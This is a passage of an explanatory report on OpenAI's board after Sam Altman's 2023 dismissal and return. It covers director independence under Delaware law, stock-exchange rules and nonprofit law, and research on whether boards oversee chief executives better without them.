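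Altman had no vote on the new directors and policies, but his letter to the staff suggested that he expected to be involved. He listed the new board's tasks as recruiting directors, improving the governance structure and overseeing the review, and said he looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps". This may have been only a courtesy. But a chief executive without a board seat can still have a say in who fills the others, especially if, like Altman, he helped pick the people doing the recruiting.

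No public record shows the three directors refusing Altman anything in those months. They may have done so privately, but they were new, they were busy rebuilding the board, and they had just watched the staff defeat a board that opposed him. Nearly all the board's members had changed at the same time as Altman lost his seat, and an investigation was under way. The period is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if OpenAI kept its chief executive off the board permanently.

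### Toner and McCauley object

On the day OpenAI published the summary of the review, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, they argued that a company could not reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to step in. They counted Altman's return to the board among the bad signs.

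In a podcast the same month, Toner said the directors had taken so long to act because Altman always had "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation of why it wasn't a big deal" (Fortune, 2024).

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they regretted Toner's return to matters they believed WilmerHale had examined thoroughly. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", and pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

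The point about ChatGPT helps explain why management might not have seen the release as a major event, but not why a board should hear about a new public product from Twitter. Taylor and Summers had first-hand experience of Altman's candor, but only about six months of it, and they had already backed him, which put their own judgment at stake. Directors might call him forthcoming whether he was telling them the full truth or giving them the innocuous explanations that Toner described. To tell the difference, a board needs sources of information other than the chief executive.

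### Arrivals and departures since the dismissal

The table lists every director since Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023. Until October 2025 they sat on the board of the original nonprofit, which then became the OpenAI Foundation.

| Director | Joined | Left | Background and known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Before 2023 | | Chief executive of Quora; voted to dismiss Altman |
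| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, co-founder of the AI company Sierra; on the board that Altman proposed |
| Lawrence Summers | November 2023 | November 2025 | Economist and former US Treasury secretary; spoke with Altman before joining |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | | Former head of the Gates Foundation, director of Pfizer when she joined; Nadella suggested her |
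| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | | Former general counsel of Sony and president of Sony Entertainment |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | By April 2026 | Chief executive of Instacart when she joined; later an OpenAI executive |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | | Retired US Army general, former director of the National Security Agency |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
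| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | | Head of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, senior executive at BlackRock |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, former partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | | Chief executive of the bank BNY, previously at Goldman Sachs for 26 years |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

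Neither director is known to have left over a disagreement with Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that Summers resigned after the publication of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, while also giving up several other public commitments. Simo became OpenAI's head of product and business, a job she left in July 2026 because of a chronic illness, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026). The Information's April 2026 list of directors no longer included her.

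Simo went from overseeing Altman as a director to working for him. Nothing suggests that she was lenient with him while on the board, but a test of independence based only on a director's present job would miss the possibility of such a move. If outside directors know that the chief executive may one day offer them an important post, some may hesitate to antagonize him.

Vélez and Vince joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation emphasized their experience of using technology to change financial services, which Taylor said would be valuable as OpenAI served more businesses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027. Both explanations are plausible and compatible. Vince was once Goldman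 Sachs's chief risk officer, a job that involves saying no, although the risks were financial. Like Vélez, he also runs a large company, and he may naturally see a dispute from the chief executive's side.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests, and he advises the US government's center for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, in his government role, he will stay out of all matters that concern OpenAI and all evaluations of models. He votes on the Foundation's board but is only an observer at OpenAI Group.

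### Who chose them?

The nonprofit's directors fill its vacant seats themselves. Altman had no vote when the board chose Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo, but he was a director when each of the next six joined. OpenAI's announcements of March 2024, July 2026 and September 2026 described the new directors' qualifications but not who had proposed them or whether Altman helped choose them. The public knows how the first three got their seats mainly because Musk sued and the text messages became evidence.

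Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article described the board as filled with Altman's allies. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified that she was concerned about the new directors after Altman's reinstatement. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) argued that the new members were pressing the company harder for investor returns and that the board was unlikely to dismiss Altman again.

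Calling these directors "allies" goes further than the public evidence. Most have no known personal tie to Altman, and D'Angelo once voted to dismiss him. Olson's prediction is easier to support. Based on changes announced by early December 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors, including Altman. Of the other ten, only D'Angelo was there before the dismissal. The remaining nine are what researchers call co-opted directors, meaning they joined under the chief executive they oversee. All nine accepted their seats knowing what had happened to the board that tried to remove him. People who thought Altman should go would have had little reason to join, so the board could have ended up friendly to him even if he had never picked anyone.

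In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

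Toner's critical paper of October 2023 put her board seat in doubt. Three years later, the board appointed Christiano, who published a much more alarming assessment as he joined. His appointment is some evidence that the directors will now tolerate open concern about safety. It is weaker evidence that they would act on that concern against Altman's wishes, because Christiano criticized the whole industry rather than a decision by Altman, and he has only one of eleven votes.

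## May a chief executive sit on the board?

Sam Altman may lawfully sit and vote on OpenAI's boards, and Dario Amodei may do so on Anthropic's. Delaware company law neither requires nor forbids a chief executive to sit on the board. Stock exchanges and the state of California limit how many insiders a board may have, but they allow the chief executive to be one of them. English charity law normally doesn't allow a charity's chief executive to sit on its board.

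### The job and the seat

The Delaware Code requires only that a director be a human being. A company can add other qualifications in its charter or bylaws, so it could permanently bar its chief executive from the board. It could instead limit the chief executive's voting power, because a charter may give some directors more or less than one vote. A mission-driven company might, for example, give its chief executive a full vote on budgets but half a vote on the release of new models.

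A chief executive's job is legally separate from a seat on the board. The bylaws or the board determine how a company chooses its officers, but removing a director is normally up to the stockholders. Fellow directors can't do it, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, which describes a 2010 case in which a court struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board. A chief executive whom the board dismisses may therefore remain a director. To avoid this, a company can have the chief executive sign a resignation from the board in advance, to take effect when their employment ends.

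OpenAI's directors could remove Altman as both chief executive and director in 2023 because they ran a nonprofit without stockholders. The Code allows such a corporation's charter to depart from the usual rules.

Two exceptions in the Code could have protected Helen Marsh, the director in the hypothetical case, from removal by the chief executive's votes. If a company staggers its directors' terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, stockholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If a separate class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove her without cause, so a chief executive with most of the ordinary votes could not.

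### What the stock exchanges require

Companies that list their shares must also follow the exchange's rules. Nasdaq requires most directors to be independent. Cooley's *Comparison of Nasdaq and NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements, Quantitative Listing Standards* (2024) summarizes Nasdaq's definition of an independent director as someone who has not worked for the company in the last three years and has no relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgment.

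Some ties prevent a director from counting as independent, whatever the board thinks. Securities Lawyer 101's *Nasdaq Director Independence Standards Rule 5605* (2026) lists recent employment, a close relative who is or recently was an executive officer, and more than $120,000 in pay from the company, excluding board fees, within any twelve months. Nasdaq also disqualifies an executive of a business whose yearly payments to or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more. A director who passes all these tests counts as independent only if the board also finds that they are.

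A chief executive may sit on the board, but he doesn't count toward the majority of independent directors because he isn't independent. He also can't sit on the committees that oversee the accounts and set executives' pay, because Nasdaq reserves both for independent directors. He can't be in the room while the pay committee discusses or votes on his pay.

The New York Stock Exchange has the same three-year rule, the same $120,000 limit and the same requirement of an independent majority. Its rules differ from Nasdaq's in a few ways that can change the result:

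- The board must find that a director has "no material relationship" with the company, and it must consider the interests of any organization the director belongs to as well as the director's own.
- The limit on business dealings is $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue, whichever is greater, and it applies to any current employee of that firm, not just its executives.
- A committee made up entirely of independent directors must select or recommend candidates for the board. Nasdaq also allows the independent directors to do this by a vote among themselves, without a committee.

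Under New York Stock Exchange rules, gifts to a charity that a director runs do not count as business dealings, but the company must disclose large ones and the board must consider whether they matter. NYSE (2026) also says that even a large shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because "the concern is independence from management".

Both exchanges make an exception for controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The reasoning is that a majority holder can choose the directors anyway, and that a parent company has a legitimate interest in running its subsidiary.

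The exception does not depend on the controlling holder's motive, so it can cover a nonprofit that controls a company to protect a mission or a founder who wants to avoid interference. The rule matters for Anthropic, whose co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on general shareholder matters.

NYSE rules also give a newly listed company a year to reach an independent majority. They let third parties with a legal right to nominate directors do so without going through the nominating committee.

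Dunshee (2026) reviewed the exchanges' rule changes up to September 2026 and described none that altered the tests of independence.

### Nonprofits in California and England

Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code allows no more than 49% of a charitable nonprofit's board members to be "interested persons". An interested person is anyone the nonprofit has paid for services in the previous twelve months, as an employee, a contractor or otherwise, or a close relative of such a person. Reasonable pay for serving as a director doesn't count. A board of nine may therefore have up to four interested members, and the chief executive can be one of them. If a board exceeds the cap, a court can order it to add or remove directors, but the nonprofit's transactions remain valid.

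The cap is easy to check but narrow. It covers a paid chief executive's sister but not a close friend. Read literally, it also counts only pay from the nonprofit itself, so it might not cover an executive paid solely by a company that the nonprofit controls.

The cap probably doesn't apply by its own force to a Delaware nonprofit that works in California, such as the OpenAI Foundation. Section 5227 covers the board of "any corporation", but a 2007 version of the California Code applied the general provisions of the state's nonprofit law to corporations organized under that law or expressly made subject to it by statute. American courts also usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to the makeup of a board.

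The question makes little practical difference at the OpenAI Foundation. Altman is the only one of its eleven directors known to work for OpenAI, so the board would almost certainly satisfy the cap. California's attorney general can also negotiate commitments that the state's statute may not require, and obtained the promise of an independent majority at OpenAI Group this way.

Under English charity law, trustees (a charity's board members) should generally not profit from their position, so they normally serve unpaid. A charity that wants an employee as a trustee needs specific authority, usually from its governing document or from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The chief executive therefore typically attends trustees' meetings and reports to the board but has no vote. Some charities do get permission for a paid chief executive to be a trustee.

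### Two professors at Oracle

Delaware judges have often looked beyond a director's formal status. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, did so in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Shareholders had accused four directors of the software company Oracle of selling stock in January 2001 while knowing that the company's results would disappoint. One was the chief executive, Larry Ellison, who had sold $894 million worth. When Oracle announced the results in March, the share price fell 21% in a day.

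Oracle asked two directors, both Stanford University professors who had joined the board after these events, to decide whether the company should sue their colleagues. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the two directors concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should not sue. They then asked the court to end the shareholders' case.

On paper, the professors were hard to fault. Both had tenure, neither raised money for the university, and both offered to give up their committee fees if the court thought the money compromised them. But the accused directors had many ties to Stanford:

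- Michael Boskin was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the two committee members.
- Donald Lucas had given the university $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a family foundation that had given it $11.7 million.
- Ellison's medical foundation had given or pledged nearly $10 million, and he had been discussing a $170 million scholarship program with Stanford at around the time the professors were considering whether to join Oracle's board.

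The professors' report left out many of these connections, and the shareholders' lawyers brought them to light during the case.

Oracle's committee argued that directors lack independence only if the accused person dominates and controls them. Strine agreed that nobody dominated the professors, but he rejected the test and refused to end the case. He argued that no sensible person would let one of two rich brothers on the same board investigate the other, even if neither needed the other's money. He asked instead whether a director is, "for any substantial reason", unable to decide with only the company's interests in mind. He reasoned that directors care about friendship and their standing among colleagues as well as money, and that courts should not assume they are "persons of unusual social bravery".

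The decision is easy to overstate. Strine turned down the request because the committee had to prove its own independence and had left too much doubt, not because he found that the professors had been biased. Dallum (2009) points out that courts rarely turn down such requests. Strine admitted that his result was in tension with earlier rulings, some of which had given friendship little weight.

Strine also thought that it is easier to refuse a colleague's proposal than to accuse him of serious wrongdoing. If he was right, a director may be independent enough to turn down the chief executive's budget but not to investigate his honesty. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers had the harder job when they oversaw the WilmerHale review of Altman. A fixed list of independent directors can't reflect this difference, which is why Strine criticized the stock exchanges' definitions as "blanket labels that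 do not take into account the decision at issue".

### When must a director step aside?

Even a director with no general ties to management may have a personal interest in a particular decision. The usual remedy is recusal, which means withdrawing from the discussion or the vote. Section 144 of the Delaware Code, which the state rewrote in 2025, protects directors and officers from lawsuits over a conflict of interest if the company takes certain steps, but recusal is not one of those steps.

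Suppose a company wants to invest in a business that its chief executive partly owns. Section 144 protects him if the directors know the important facts about his interest and involvement in the deal, and if a majority of the directors without a conflict approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two directors without a conflict must approve or recommend the deal. The section also protects him if stockholders with no stake in the deal approve it, or if the deal is proved fair.

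The chief executive may negotiate the investment, attend the meeting, count toward the quorum and vote, but his vote doesn't count toward the required majority. If OpenAI Group had accepted the reported proposal to invest in Helion, Altman could have done all of this without losing the protection, as long as the other directors knew about his stake and a majority of those without a conflict approved. A company's own policy can be stricter.

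Ellison's later experience suggests why a chief executive might step aside anyway. Oracle bought NetSuite, a software company in which he also held a large stake, and shareholders sued. The court let the case proceed because it doubted that Oracle's twelve-member board was independent of its founder, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Chancery Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Oracle Shareholder Derivative Action* (2018). But Ellison had withdrawn from Oracle's deliberations, and a special committee with its own advisers had handled the purchase. After a trial, the judge ruled for the defendants and praised the committee as "well-functioning", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023). The judge found that Ellison was not Oracle's controlling stockholder merely because he could potentially influence the board.

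Under Section 144, a benefit that all stockholders share does not count as a personal interest. This gap is especially important for a mission-driven company. If an unsafe model would raise the share price, a chief executive who owns billions of dollars in stock gains alongside the other stockholders, so his holding alone does not give him a conflict under the statute.

### The 2025 presumption

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature amended the state's corporate law to give much more weight to the exchanges' "blanket labels". Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that many observers saw the amendments as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving the state after unwelcome court decisions.

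If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence tests, courts must now presume that she has no conflict in any deal to which she isn't a party. To overcome the presumption, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that she has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. When the deal involves a controlling stockholder, the board must also apply the exchange's tests to her ties with that stockholder.

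The amendments also narrowed who counts as a controlling stockholder. Someone with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board now qualifies only with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have equivalent power. Ellison held nearly a quarter of Oracle's votes in 2001. A founder with that stake would generally not be a controller under the new definition, even if the directors admired him.

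On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the SB21 provisions that protect directors, officers and controlling stockholders from damages and court orders when a company follows the required steps. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advised companies to get approval for any deal with a controlling stockholder from either an informed committee of directors without conflicts or the minority stockholders.

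A judge first applied the presumption in June 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ayers v. Foley*. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) reports that a stockholder of a financial company challenged a one-time stock grant of $50 million to its founder and chairman, who was not its chief executive, and the pay its directors had set for themselves. The two committees that approved the grant consisted of directors who had met the exchange's standards. The judge found that the complaint lacked the facts needed to overcome the presumption and dismissed the claim over the grant. The claim over the directors' pay went ahead because they were parties to that decision.

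Before stockholders can sue on a company's behalf, they usually have to show that its board could not fairly decide whether to bring the case itself. The ruling extended the presumption to that stage, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*.

A good argument for the presumption is that directors of large companies tend to know one another, and without it a determined lawyer could base a lawsuit on any shared club or university. But the presumption starts with a board's finding about its own members. Social ties of the kind that troubled Strine rarely cause a director to fail an exchange's independence tests, and the stockholder must now find and describe those ties in detail before most of the evidence is available.

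The presumption might not have helped Oracle's professors, because their committee had to prove its own independence and the amended statute does not mention that requirement. The presumption also covers only listed companies, so it can help Anthropic's directors after the company's public offering, but not OpenAI Group's directors while its shares remain unlisted.

### One board under each rule

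A hypothetical board has nine members, including the chief executive. A second member runs a firm with $100 million in annual revenue that sells the organization $3 million of cooling equipment a year. A third advises management for $100,000 a year. The other six have no job or contract with the organization and no family ties there. The table applies the exchange rules as if the organization were a listed company, and the charity rules as if it were a nonprofit.

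| Rule | Chief executive | Supplier's chief executive | Paid adviser | Is this board allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Not independent | Under the $5 million limit, so the board decides | Under the $120,000 limit, so the board decides | Yes, with six to eight independent directors |
| New York Stock Exchange | Not independent | Over the $2 million limit, so not independent | Under the $120,000 limit, so the board decides | Yes, with six or seven independent directors |
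| California's 49% cap | Interested | Probably not interested, because the nonprofit pays her firm rather than her | Interested | Yes, with two interested directors out of a permitted four |
| English charity law | Normally not a trustee | May stay if the contract meets the conditions for paying trustees | May stay on the same conditions | Only with special authority for the chief executive |
| Delaware courts | Conflicted over his own pay | Conflicted over the equipment contract | Conflicted over her fee, and possibly over the chief executive's future if he controls it | Yes, but the answer may change with each decision |

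The supplier's chief executive can count as independent under one exchange's rules but not the other's, even though her business with the company is the same. The adviser could qualify as independent under both, but federal rules would keep her off the audit committee, whose members may not take consulting fees.

If the chief executive held most of the votes, the listed company could use the exemption for controlled companies and put his own staff in place of several of the six directors without ties. It would need only enough independent directors to fill the audit committee, which has at least three members. If the six stayed, they could count as independent on either exchange even if he had suggested all of them.

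## Do boards oversee better without the chief executive?

The law mostly lets companies decide whether the chief executive gets a board seat, and they usually follow custom. In the United States the chief executive nearly always has one, according to Center for Governance's *Should the CEO Be on the Board?* (2025), a report from an institute founded by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In Britain, 98% of the chief executives of the 150 largest listed companies had a seat in 2024. Norwegian law keeps chief executives off the board, and only 26% of listed Brazilian companies include theirs. American nonprofits also include theirs less often. In *Who sits at the boardroom table?*, a survey by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, only 30% of nonprofit boards included the chief executive by virtue of the job. OpenAI and Anthropic give Sam Altman and Dario Amodei full votes on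 their boards, following the custom of listed companies in the United States and Britain.

### What a seat is good for

Outside directors work part-time and get most of what they know about the company from management. A chief executive who attends board meetings, even as a guest, can explain a plan, answer questions at once and hear objections first-hand. These benefits are probably the most common argument for giving chief executives a board seat. The Center for Governance expects them to attend most board meetings whether or not they are members. Having a seat also doesn't ensure that chief executives share what they know. Sam Altman was on OpenAI's board in 2022, when fellow director Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

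A better argument for having the chief executive on the board is that a chief executive who helped make a decision may work harder to carry it out. Directors and managers are also less likely to become opposing camps. A British governance expert told the center that a board without executives ends up as people who don't run the business supervising those who do, though that fairly describes the job of a board that guards a mission.

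The center also reports a legal argument that a chief executive with a board seat shares the directors' liability for the board's decisions. The argument is weak in Delaware, where officers owe the company the same duties of loyalty and care as directors.

A board seat might also make a chief executive more candid. He may mention a half-formed worry to fellow directors that he would keep from people who only evaluate him. But the other directors can still dismiss him, so if he fears for his job, he has a reason to keep quiet with or without a seat.

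### What a seat costs

In November 2023, OpenAI had six directors, and dismissing Altman took four votes. If he had not been a director, the board would have had five members, and three votes would have been enough. The three outside directors could have acted without Ilya Sutskever, who changed sides within days. They would still have faced opposition from the staff and Microsoft, but the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have had less reason to rush, because the vote could have passed even if one of them had defected.

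A chief executive with a vote on the board also has a say in who joins it. This matters more at a nonprofit whose directors fill their own vacancies. Boards usually address this by leaving nominations to a committee of outsiders, but the chief executive may still influence the choice. Sam Altman had no seat on OpenAI's board when he proposed three new directors in November 2023.

Critics also worry that a chief executive can fill board meetings with the subjects he prefers. One experienced chair told the Center for Governance that boards with the chief executive as a member tend to drift from strategy into daily operations. The center replies that much of his power comes from his job rather than his seat. Even without a vote, he would still know the business better than anyone else in the room, and his staff would still write most of the papers.

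When the chief executive attends board meetings, the hardest harm to measure is what directors leave unsaid. Most people the center interviewed thought that a chief executive should leave the room when the board discusses his pay, performance or successor. But a problem with his performance may first come up while he is present, during a discussion of something else, such as a product delay. A Norwegian expert said bluntly that directors who speak less freely in front of the chief executive should not be directors. That is a good standard for choosing directors, but few people find it easy to question a colleague's honesty to his face, and the board may need to discuss whether the chief executive is honest.

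### Between a full seat and none

Some organizations give the chief executive a board seat without a vote. *Should your CEO serve as a board member* (2016), by BoardSource, an American adviser to nonprofit boards, opposes making the chief executive a member but notes that members can serve with or without voting rights. Among charitable foundations, independent foundations are the most likely to give their chief executive a vote, and community and public foundations are the least likely, according to the Council on Foundations.

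Giving Altman a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board would have solved the counting problem in 2023, but it would not have helped directors who wanted to talk without him, because non-voting members normally receive board papers and attend meetings.

If the chief executive attends only by invitation, he will probably still be at most meetings, but the board can routinely meet without him by starting an hour before he arrives. If he is a member, the directors have to ask him to leave, and he may reasonably wonder why. A board can get much the same benefit while keeping him as a member if it holds a private session at every meeting, whether or not there is anything to discuss.

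OpenAI uses a third arrangement, a voting chief executive with an outside chair. The chair can put unwelcome subjects on the agenda, make sure that quieter directors speak and send the chief executive out when necessary. But the chair also has to work closely with him between meetings. One expert warned the Center for Governance that if they become too close, they may settle matters beforehand and make the board's discussion a formality. Anthropic's president chairs its board, so the company lacks even the formal safeguard of an outside chair.

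### How success buys a friendlier board

A board can become friendly to the chief executive without anyone breaking a rule. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain this with a model in which the existing directors and the chief executive bargain over who fills vacant seats. It works roughly as follows:

1. The directors cannot observe the chief executive's ability directly, so they estimate it from the company's results.
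2. If he looks worse than a likely successor, they replace him.
3. If he looks better, they would lose something if he left. He can use this to bargain for higher pay or for new directors who are less independent.
4. The new board decides how closely to examine him. This takes effort, and the less independent the directors are, the more they dislike it.
5. If they look closely and find that he is worse than they thought, they can still replace him.

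For example, suppose a typical successor would be worth 100 to the company. After an ordinary year, the directors estimate the chief executive is worth 105. A close examination would show that he is worth either 125 or 85, with equal probability. If he is worth 85, they replace him and the company gains 15, so the examination is worth 7.5 on average.

After an excellent year, the directors raise their estimate of the chief executive to 130, and an examination would show either 150 or 110. They would keep him in either case, so they gain nothing by examining him. Even perfectly independent directors would therefore have less reason to do it. The directors would also now lose 30 if he left, up from 5, which gives him more leverage over who joins the board. Because an examination could lead to his dismissal, he uses that leverage to get directors who won't look closely.

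This reasoning only partly applies to a mission-driven company. Strong sales give the chief executive more leverage, as they would at any company, but they don't make it less useful for the board to examine his conduct on safety.

Altman's return in 2023 fits the bargaining part of the model quite well, since the support of the staff and Microsoft gave him a say in the new board. But one episode doesn't show that boards generally work this way.

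### Why a harsher board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive who knows more about the company than the directors do. If the chief executive shares that information, the directors give better advice, but they also get better at spotting decisions they would want to overrule. A more independent board monitors more closely, so the chief executive has more to lose by sharing information with it.

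Suppose that good advice is worth 10 to the chief executive, and that he loses 40 if the board overrules a favorite project. With a friendly board, sharing what he knows raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 4, so he shares it. With a tough board, the chance rises by 50 points and the expected loss is 20, so he keeps quiet. The tough board then has less information for advising him and for deciding whether to stop him. Shareholders may therefore do better with a board friendly enough that he shares what he knows.

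This is the most serious economic argument against making a board as independent as possible, and it depends on the chief executive controlling what the directors learn. If they can hear from the safety staff or an outside auditor, his silence does less harm and they can be tougher on him. Advising and monitoring can also be given to different people. He could then be open with his advisers without helping his monitors, as long as the advisers don't pass everything on. Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare single boards with two-board systems, such as Germany's, in which a supervisory board oversees a separate management board.

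The model is about a board's attitude, so it doesn't directly support giving the chief executive a seat. A board of friendly outsiders who met with him informally would learn just as much from him.

### Do independent boards make more money?

Researchers have mostly tested board independence by asking whether it raises profits or the value of the company's shares. Solarino and Boyd (2023), in *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions*, pooled 209 results from 86 articles on companies in 40 countries, with 474,349 observations in all. The average correlation between independence and financial performance was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The margin of error ran from −0.03 to 0.01. The result was much the same for most ways of measuring independence:

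| Measure of independence | Results pooled | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Different people are chair and chief executive | 70 | −0.01 |
| More directors from outside the company | 49 | −0.02 |
| More directors without any ties to it | 69 | 0.02 |
| Fewer outsiders with personal or business ties to it | 12 | −0.12 |
| Fewer managers below the chief executive | 9 | −0.05 |

Only the −0.12 is statistically significant. It suggests that companies do slightly better with some directors who have ties to the business, but it rests on few studies. Solarino and Boyd also list earlier pooled studies, or meta-analyses. An influential one from 1998 found correlations with company performance of 0.023 for outside directors and −0.036 for having one person as both chief executive and chair. The largest correlation on the list, 0.08, would account for less than 1% of the differences in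 performance between companies.

Not every review reaches the same conclusion. *Corporate boards and firm performance*, a meta-analysis of 148 studies from 31 countries, reports significant positive effects for independent boards. But it also reports a positive effect for combining the roles of chair and chief executive, so it offers little support for limiting the chief executive's power.

An average near zero can hide real effects that cancel out. The results Solarino and Boyd pooled varied far more than chance would explain, and independence was associated with better performance in countries where people value family, religion and community more. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders, and a successful chief executive may bargain to keep them out. Both would make outsiders look less useful than they are.

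*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoided much of this problem by studying companies that had to add outside directors under new American rules, which followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covers 2,897 companies and gives the size of the effects. The share of companies whose boards had an independent majority rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% in 2005.

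The researchers judged a company likely to be hard for outsiders to understand if few financial analysts followed it, or if the analysts' forecasts were inaccurate or far apart. Adding outside directors made no difference on average. But a one-standard-deviation increase in their share of the board raised the return on assets by 1.6 percentage points where information was easy to get, and lowered it by 2.2 points where information was hard to get.

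Frontier AI companies are probably in the second group, because many of the important facts about them are technical and secret. The profit figures don't apply to safety, but the explanation for them plausibly does, since directors who don't understand a model can't judge whether it is ready for release. This is at least as strong a reason to inform outside directors better as it is to appoint fewer of them.

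Later research points to a risk in the usual compromise, a board on which the chief executive is the only insider. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) compared such boards with boards that had several insiders, among about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 2003 to 2014. Chief executives who were the only insider earned 82% more, and their companies were 27% more likely to commit financial misconduct, according to Harbert College of Business' *Research reveals interesting take on lone-insider boards* (2017). Zorn's explanation is that other insiders give the directors information that the chief executive has not filtered. Posner (2017) adds that attention from analysts and large investors offset some of the excess pay and poor performance, but not the misconduct.

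Altman is the only known insider on OpenAI's board. The study did not compare boards with one insider to boards with none, so it can't show whether removing him from the board would improve oversight. It does suggest that adding a second insider might, and OpenAI's history offers some support for this. In 2023, Sutskever was both a senior manager and a director, and he gave the outside directors most of their written evidence about management.

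### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Financial performance may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, a survey of the research, Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) concluded that a board's makeup was unrelated to the company's performance but was associated with the board's decisions, including whether to replace the chief executive. Of those decisions, replacing the chief executive matters most for independence.

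*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) examines board independence by when directors joined rather than by their formal ties. Directors who joined after the chief executive took office count as co-opted, on the theory that the chief executive probably had a say in their appointment. At large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, co-opted directors made up an average of 47% of the board, although 69% of directors counted as independent.

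Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was much weaker on heavily co-opted boards. When the co-opted share rose from its average to about 0.79, one standard deviation higher, their measure of the link fell by almost two-thirds, from 1.33 to 0.48. The chief executive's pay also rose with the co-opted share but did not become more dependent on results. The proportion of formally independent directors explained very little. Closer monitoring seemed to come only from independent directors who had joined before the chief executive.

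Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so the researchers counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must include some people who were not fired. Co-option also rises with a chief executive's years in the job, though the results held when the researchers corrected for this. Other things being equal, chief executives left more often under co-opted boards, but their departures depended less on performance.

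The researchers also tested whether co-option was the cause, using the same rule change as Duchin and colleagues. The independent directors that companies had to add were co-opted, because they joined under the sitting chief executive. The results mostly held in this test. The reform was meant to make boards more independent, but it may have made some of them friendlier to the chief executive.

As of early December 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors had joined after Altman first became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The other two were Altman himself and Adam D'Angelo.

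9 ÷ 11 = 0.82

This is slightly more than one standard deviation above the study's average. If the count starts instead in November 2023, when Altman got his job back, Bret Taylor might not count as co-opted, because he arrived as part of the same settlement. The share would then be 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, which is still high.

The number is based on when directors joined, not who chose them, so it doesn't measure loyalty. Three of the nine joined when Altman had no vote on the board. The study's results are averages across publicly traded companies, and OpenAI isn't one. Still, they give some reason to doubt a board on which almost nobody helped hire the chief executive.

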